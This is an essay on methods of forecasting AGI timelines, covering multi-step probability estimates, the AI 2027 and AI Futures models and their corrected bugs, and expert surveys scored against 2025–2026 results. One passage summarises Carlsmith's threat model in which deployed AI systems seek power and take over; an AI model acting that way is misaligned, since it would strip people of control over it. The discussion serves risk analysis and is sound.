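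Doctors do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they gave the last an average of 50%. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

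In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians considered a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students considered only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. The excess over 100% came from dividing the future into several specific possibilities.

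Anyone could therefore make AGI seem less likely by listing wars, regulations and chip shortages, or more likely by listing promising research methods, without presenting new evidence. The doctors' results don't show which kind of question gives better answers. A longer list may remind people of real possibilities they had overlooked, or it may just draw attention to the ones it mentions.

Adding numbers to the list can reverse the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told all participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. The participants then rated how likely infection was on an unmarked scale from 0 to 100.

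| What participants read besides the 58% total | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| One type of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven types of flea cause them | 61 |
| Seven types cause them, with a small percentage for each | 48 |

In a later experiment, participants thought a headache was less likely when they read about a 70% cause and a 0.001% cause than when they read only about the 70% cause. Karmarkar and Kupor think small percentages prompt people to come up with reasons the outcome might not happen. They measured impressions on a scale, so the results may not apply to forecasters who write down a figure for each route and add them up. But the results suggest that a table of small probabilities can make an outcome feel less likely than the table's total implies.

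These experiments are good evidence that descriptions influence judgement. They can't show that multi-step estimates are usually too low, because none of them involved collecting people's conditional probabilities, multiplying them and comparing the products with what happened.

### When multiplying works

Yudkowsky advised people never to use the method. One of his examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going well, and that he had left out alternative routes on purpose because he considered them all much less likely than the main one. He had hoped to find that cryonics worked, and would have signed up if his estimate had passed a threshold he set beforehand.

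Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully account for them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of getting frozen and staying frozen, which by Kaufman's figures had only about a 3% chance of going well. If it did go well, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that someone would develop a way to revive people. To get every later probability right, Kaufman would have had to consider explanations like this at each of roughly 30 steps.

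He also described a use of the method that works fairly well. Businesses estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by breaking the process into steps. If 40% of visitors open a product page, 25% of those put the product in their basket and half of those pay, then 5% of all visitors buy it. The steps are far from independent, since a keen customer is more likely to complete all of them. Multiplying the percentages still works because the business measures each one among people who completed the previous step, which makes it a conditional probability.

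Forecasters of AGI have no such records for steps that nobody has completed. They can estimate a step better when it resembles something that has happened many times, such as building a chip factory on schedule. Breaking up the problem may still help with the other steps, because people tend to underestimate how much a plan requires. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used this method all the time, though that is only one person's memory.

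The AI researcher Steven Byrnes joked that there is a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. He agreed that people treat optional steps as required and estimate conditional probabilities badly, but thought that some readers had learned the name of the fallacy without learning what the mistakes were. Anyone who objects to an argument by naming the fallacy should be able to say which probability is too low or which route to the outcome is missing.

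Byrnes also showed that earlier successes are not always evidence that later steps will succeed. If a team noticed and fixed three problems after they occurred, that is no reason to expect it to prevent a fourth, and may be a reason to doubt that it will. There is more reason for confidence if the team prevented the first three. A forecaster therefore has to specify how a step succeeded before she can say what its success implies about the next one.

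The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI takeover shows why the argument is hard to settle. He multiplied the chances that advanced AI becomes possible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build it, that aligning it is hard, that deployed systems seek power, that they succeed in taking over, and that the result is a catastrophe. Leaving out other routes to that outcome may matter little here, because an AI takeover would usually require most of the earlier steps. The clearest exception is the alignment step, since people might also lose control to a large network of individually well-aligned AI systems.

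Dependence between steps is a bigger concern. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of steps, 13 were positive. This is weak evidence, because there were few reviewers and the correlations overlap. It also doesn't show that any particular reviewer conditioned badly, since a consistent pessimist would give high probabilities throughout.

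Disagreement among reviewers does create a problem for anyone who combines their answers. If one reviewer gives all six steps 90% and another gives them all 30%, their products are 53% and 0.07%, which average to 27%. Averaging their answers to each step first gives 60% for every step, and a product of only 5%. The example of the easy and hard worlds works the same way, with worlds in place of reviewers. Anyone who wants the average of the reviewers' overall estimates has to multiply each reviewer's probabilities before averaging.

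### Checking a product against other estimates

A forecaster can look for these mistakes by estimating the same outcome in several ways. In this example, she has divided reaching a milestone by 2035 into five steps and given each a 70% probability, for a product of 17%.

Ideally, a forecaster also estimates the whole outcome directly before multiplying. If her direct estimate is 40% and the product is different, the difference doesn't show which figure is wrong, since the direct estimate might rest on a vivid story and the product might rest on five cautious guesses.

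Next she imagines that it is 2036 and the milestone has not arrived. She lists possible main reasons that don't overlap and gives each a probability: 20% for algorithms, 10% for chips and power, 10% for regulation, 5% for war and 10% for anything else. These total 55%, but her product implied an 83% chance of failure. Success at 17% and failure at 55% add up to only 72%, so her estimates contradict each other. Listing reasons for failure usually makes failure seem more likely, yet her total is still far below 83%, so the product is the first thing to re-examine.

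She then goes back through the steps in order. Before estimating the third, she writes a few sentences about how the first two succeeded, what that revealed about the technology and how investors and governments responded. Given those developments, she raises her estimate for each of the last three steps from 70% to 85%, which brings the product to 30%. She also sees a 10% chance of reaching the milestone if one of the listed steps fails. That adds 7 points and brings the total to 37%, close to her direct estimate.

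If she had imagined the earlier successes properly, still kept the 70% figures and found no other route, she would have had good reason to lower her direct estimate of 40% and to reconsider her list of failures. When the product is well above the direct estimate, the most likely explanations are that the list omits a step or that success at one step makes a later one harder.

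## Building a simulation of AI progress

Forecasts of early dates depend on chains of assumptions too. For AI to take over coding by 2027 or 2028, progress has to stay fast, success on test tasks has to carry over to real work, and the supply of chips has to keep growing. People who expect early dates usually put such assumptions into a simulation instead of multiplying probabilities. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates when the milestone would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. A pessimistic value usually just delays the milestone in that run, whereas a failed step rules it out when probabilities are multiplied.

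Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy was an influential early model. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She also forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The AI Futures Project puts the report's median for transformative AI at 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Davidson extended her method by adding AI's contribution to AI research, and his model originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and the same model with updated figures gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

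These models all needed an estimate of how much computation AGI requires, and the brain was the only available guide. By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate METR's time horizons instead.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic published their model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that does coding work 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company could run 30 copies for each of its human engineers using 5% of its computing power. The group later adopted a somewhat lower bar, the Automated Coder.

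The simpler of their two methods extends the time-horizon trend. The table gives their median inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work-months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
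| Chance that doublings get shorter, stay the same or get longer | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take about six months. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks, mainly because those tasks come with clear feedback and METR had timed people who weren't the best in their field.

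The program also speeds up progress as AI improves. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and computing power for the other half. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall AI progress would be almost five times as fast under Lifland's estimate.

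Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method, even though Lifland required a horizon about 80 times as long. The main reason is the possibility that doublings get shorter.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

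As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total approaches 10T without exceeding it. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon passes every finite length by December 2028, 45 months after March 2025. The next table starts from 15 minutes and leaves out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 1.5 work-months | Months to 10 work-years | Months to an infinite horizon |
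| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 8% | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

With constant doublings, Lifland's threshold comes 28 months after Jurkovic's. If each doubling is 10% shorter, it comes only eight months later.

The starting horizon doesn't affect the final column. A physicist who writes online as titotal made this one of the main points of a critique in June 2025. If AI's horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula would still give an infinite horizon by December 2028.

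The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but not the nanosecond example. It argues that doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. That is a reasonable answer, but the date on which the horizon becomes infinite still depends entirely on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shorten. Nobody has measured that rate well, and cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the time until that date.

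The main argument for shortening doubling times is that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length. By METR's definition, such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. This is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, but it doesn't tell us when. The group considers it conceivable but unlikely that growth will stay close to exponential until shortly before that AI arrives.

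Lifland tried to estimate from his own coding experience how much shorter each doubling would be than the last. He judged how much harder it is to go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks than from one-week tasks to four-week tasks, and then compared weeks with years, without first checking what his answers would imply. The first comparison implied that each doubling would be about 7% shorter than the last, and the second implied 30%. He settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% would have fitted past data badly.

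In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said it would support his view if AI's success rate began to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, as it should if AI is getting better at planning and correcting its mistakes. He thought this might not be happening yet. The unusually wide gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons would be an example of this shallower decline, unless measurement noise caused the gap.

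The faster growth since 2024 is weaker support for the argument about infinite horizons than it looks. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where that argument doesn't apply.

### The gaps between a benchmark and a job

Lifland gave more weight to their other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built and that experts work on for up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, and then how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would separate that AI from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, made its own estimates.

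| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague goals without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed at low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
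| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

This is a multi-step argument with months in place of probabilities, and some of the same mistakes are possible. Each added gap makes the date later, and overlapping gaps count the same difficulty twice. The forecasters made the gap for connected projects small because an AI that could handle month-long tasks in a huge codebase would already have most of the skills needed. They also gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, so a simulation run with one large gap tends to have others. The last gap allows for difficulties they hadn't thought of.

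The method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. They disagreed most about work without ready-made tests. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains FutureSearch's view that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need about as long to produce training examples or check an AI's attempts. FutureSearch also expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on estimates closer to fiftyfold.

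METR later found that models do worse at work that calls for judgement. This suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry about feedback, but it doesn't show that 18 months was the right figure. The forecasters could at least see from the list which numbers to argue about.

### Errors in the program

titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about earlier years. It implied that AI research in the past had gone more slowly than it would have with no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the program increased AI's contribution between 2025 and the superhuman coder.

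Suppose AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant the program to interpolate the extra speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. At the halfway point, the multiplier should have been one plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, or 1.87. Instead, the program used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

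Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted a larger change. In the original program, permanently doubling research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of software, even though new ideas get harder to find. Accounting for this made the time-horizon method's forecast 13 months later. Together with smaller changes, the corrections moved Lifland's median for that method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

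The AI Futures Project also conceded that one of its arguments for shorter doublings was wrong. It agreed that its explanation of the RE-Bench estimates was unclear, since the forecasters had entered their own dates instead of using the fitted curve directly. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor much data behind it. Lifland replied that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on an AI timeline even if they refuse to state one, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

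Lifland's argument is stronger, but the corrections show that the median deserved little confidence. It moved by 27 months, mainly because people found mistakes. The original 80% range of 2025 to 2039 was much more useful and easily included the corrected date.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group released a new program, the AI Futures Model. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the model, time horizons grow with effective compute instead of with calendar time, so a chip shortage slows their growth and AI-assisted research speeds it up. The program first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best researchers' taste, and how quickly it will improve itself after that.

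With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method had given January 2027 if doubling times shortened and September 2028 if they stayed constant, so the new date was three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
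| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the shift to a later date came from seeing 80% horizons grow more slowly than expected. Nearly all the rest came from the authors changing their equations and their assumptions about the future, so it would be a mistake to treat the shift as news about AI.

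The assumption about doublings still made a large difference. When Kokotajlo made them constant and kept his other inputs, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time since 2024, about four months, the date became 2030. The horizon that an Automated Coder needs had a similarly large effect.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the group's conclusions held up fairly well in a simpler model. In that model, the predicted date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation advances as AI improves. The other inputs have modest effects.

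For milestones beyond coding, the forecaster also has to estimate how fast AI improves itself. In the 2025 model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% more time than the one before. The doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations, so rapid acceleration remained quite possible.

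### From time horizons to coding speed

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, this time largely because of new data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because of METR's revised tasks and newly tested models. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

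The August revision reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. The authors were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. Their preferred input became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

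Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2, the top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
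| Required uplift is 10 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 10 to 32 delays the date by only nine months, so the choice of threshold matters less than it did with time horizons. But the choice between the two measurements of current uplift moves the date by 20 months.

The growth rate is also uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project, uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among selected heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo used a lower rate than the surveys implied because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

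One reader of the August post asked how a speed-up could show that a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers. An AI could make programmers 20 times as fast and still achieve nothing without them. The full model partly deals with this by estimating what share of coding tasks AI can do alone, but the simple formula doesn't.

The third input is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guessed how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that he got similar dates from uplift, revenue and time horizons, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but he chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same forecast of effective compute. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously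 chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

The authors used the same program, but their forecasts still differ. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives their dates for the Automated Coder after personal adjustments, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
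| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland were not converging on a date for TED-AI either, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions to check its pace against actual progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data arrived, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

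The scenario's accuracy varied by subject. AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario. That curve came from a separate calculation with its own bug.

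Some of the shortfall has little to do with AI's abilities. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping research in early 2025, which made later progress look further behind. Their biggest miss by August was a survey measure of public attention to AI. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so leaving that measure out would bring the predicted dates forward.

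The August post dates the automation of coding in the scenario to the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until mid-2027. This calculation assumes the same slowdown throughout the scenario, but the authors have so far graded only its slower years. The scenario's most important claim, that AI accelerates its own development during 2027, has not yet been tested. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the start of that acceleration from late 2027 to mid-2028.

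### What a simulation adds to a trend line

The close match on time horizons barely tests the more complicated parts of the model. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives a horizon of 60 minutes nine months later. Making each doubling 10% shorter gives 65 minutes. METR couldn't have distinguished these results, although the two assumptions imply very different dates for a ten-year horizon. The forecasters did well to choose a doubling time shorter than METR's long-run seven months, but anyone could have made that forecast by extrapolating a simple trend, without the rest of the model.

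A simulation is more useful than a straight line when the causes of the trend are likely to change. It can estimate what happens if chip production slows while AI takes over more of the research, which extrapolation can't do. One objection, from titotal, was that the time-horizon data were too few to support so many inputs. The group replied that it would otherwise have to adjust for the same factors by intuition, and nobody could inspect that reasoning. For example, titotal could find the bug only because the group had published its code.

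The range of dates from a simulation reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not mistakes in the equations. Lifland therefore still sets his dates later than the model's, and in August Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. These adjustments are judgements about how wrong the model might be, and running more simulations cannot replace them.

Forecasters using such a model can roughly gauge the problem by rerunning it with a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's two dates in December 2025 were five years apart, and forecasters should count a difference like that as part of their uncertainty. When a new version of the model gives a new date, they should find out how much of the change came from measurements before revising their own forecasts.

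## Reading expert surveys and scoring past forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who work together and study the same data. Expert surveys collect judgements from hundreds or thousands of others, most of whom have never built a timelines model. Their answers depend heavily on how the organisers word the questions. By late 2026, enough short-run forecasts had also reached their target dates to show how accurate several groups had been.

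### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the method in the group's *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. She puts the response rate at 15%. That is low for surveys in general, but an analysis of 199 surveys suggests that the expected rate for a mailing of this size is about 10%.

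Because 85% of those invited did not reply, people with strong views about AI could easily be overrepresented. The team tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Some groups replied less often than others. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier. A more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date for HLMI.

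Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the HLMI median hardly changed between the first two surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in fourteen months. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median for full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116 over the same period.

Researchers seem to have shortened both forecasts by a similar proportion. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Each is a drop of roughly 35%, although the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The sample also changed, from 738 authors at two conferences to the larger group, but both samples gave similar answers about the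 risk of human extinction.

### Why jobs came 69 years after tasks

The gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs is hard to defend as a forecast, because jobs consist of tasks. Slow deployment can't explain the gap, because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption in both questions.

Probably few respondents believed in a 69-year gap. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The two groups' questions also differed in other ways. People in the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That brings the hardest cases to mind, much as a list of possible diagnoses changed the doctors' estimates. Only the HLMI question told people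 to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asks some people how likely HLMI is to exist by a given year, and asks others in what year it will reach a given probability. Someone with a settled view would describe the same distribution either way, but Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the median by ten to fifteen years, which is as large as the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still informative because AI Impacts used almost identical questions in both years.

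The date also depends on how the team combines the answers. It fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, and 2047 is the year the average reaches 50%. Suppose five people give HLMI by 2040 chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 42%, but their median is only 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis from 2024, finds that switching to medians changes the results a lot, but its writer has very little confidence that this is an improvement. He is much more confident that reports should show the range of individual answers. He also favours, with moderate confidence, treating the two questions as one, which would give a date between 2047 and 2116.

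Proponents of early dates prefer to quote 2047, and sceptics can quote 2116. The same survey produced both dates, so anyone who relies on one should mention the other.

### The LEAP panel and its 2050 median

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. Many of its experts don't build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the second round, which had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public.

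The 2050 median for AGI comes from the eighth round, in April and May 2026. It is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports the quartiles, so readers can roughly estimate the median expert's forecast without that condition.

| By the year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
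| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Interpolating in the last column gives an even chance by about 2057, so a headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" puts the panelists' forecast several years too early. But they were forecasting when experts would agree that a system qualifies as AGI. That agreement might take years, in which case AGI itself would arrive before the date they gave.

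A footnote in the institute's post gives a shorter definition of AGI that refers to "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the full definition. According to the main text, the question used the full definition, so that is the version to quote.

An earlier LEAP question caused a more serious misunderstanding. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, but someone certain that progress will be moderate could answer 20% for rapid progress if she expected a fifth of the panel to choose it. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

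A median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who knew which expert to trust would therefore still have a wide range of dates.

### What 76% of AAAI's respondents doubted

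Sceptics often cite a survey that did not include forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It appeared in a report on the future of AI research, written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers and published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

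This is evidence that many researchers expect AGI to need new ideas. It says little about when those ideas will arrive. Suppose a respondent sees a 25% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2035, and a 30% chance that somebody finds the missing idea in time if scaling fails. She belongs to the 76%, but her overall probability for 2035 is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 48%

Another respondent in the same 76% could expect AGI in the next century. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were new when the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether further progress with them would count as scaling.

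The survey is most useful against forecasts that depend on scaling alone. Anyone who makes one should explain why they think three quarters of these respondents were wrong.

### Scoring the short-run forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with events in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The time-horizon forecasts in the table come from LEAP's data, and everything else in it comes from Todd.

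| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Public 3.0 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours in a measurement of May 2026 |
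| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The misses on the two tests are very large. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a review of a separate forecasting survey, found the same thing a year earlier. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 24%.

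Todd is a little unfair to the panel about time horizons. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is above the public's median forecast but below the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Those two medians will almost certainly turn out too low anyway, since even if the time horizon doubles every seven months from April, it will reach about seven hours by the end of December.

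LEAP's data also cast doubt on the ranking. In the eighth round, superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon than the experts did, and they expected AGI in 2047 rather than 2050. They may have learned from their misses in 2025. It would be risky to assume that the group that did worst in one year will always underestimate the pace of progress.

Todd's comparison has other limits as a ranking. He mostly compares central forecasts with results and doesn't score the full probability distributions. The questions are also related, because one better model can raise a mathematics score, a programming score and a company's revenue. Todd had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some stake in the answer. But he reports his own misses, and the direction of the errors is clear even without more precise scoring.

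### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Those who also expected AI's test scores to rise slowly were wrong about that. This matters for the more distant milestones because AI's ability exceeded their forecasts while its economic effects did not.

Company leaders made the best-known forecasts that overestimated the speed of AI progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted one success, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that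 agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-getting claims, so one success in five isn't a fair estimate of these people's accuracy.

Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. The rule works for claims that came true late, but it can't yet be tested on those that haven't come true, whose error grows every month. Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Even the scenario *AI 2027*, whose overall pace was too fast, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

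### The miss in mathematics

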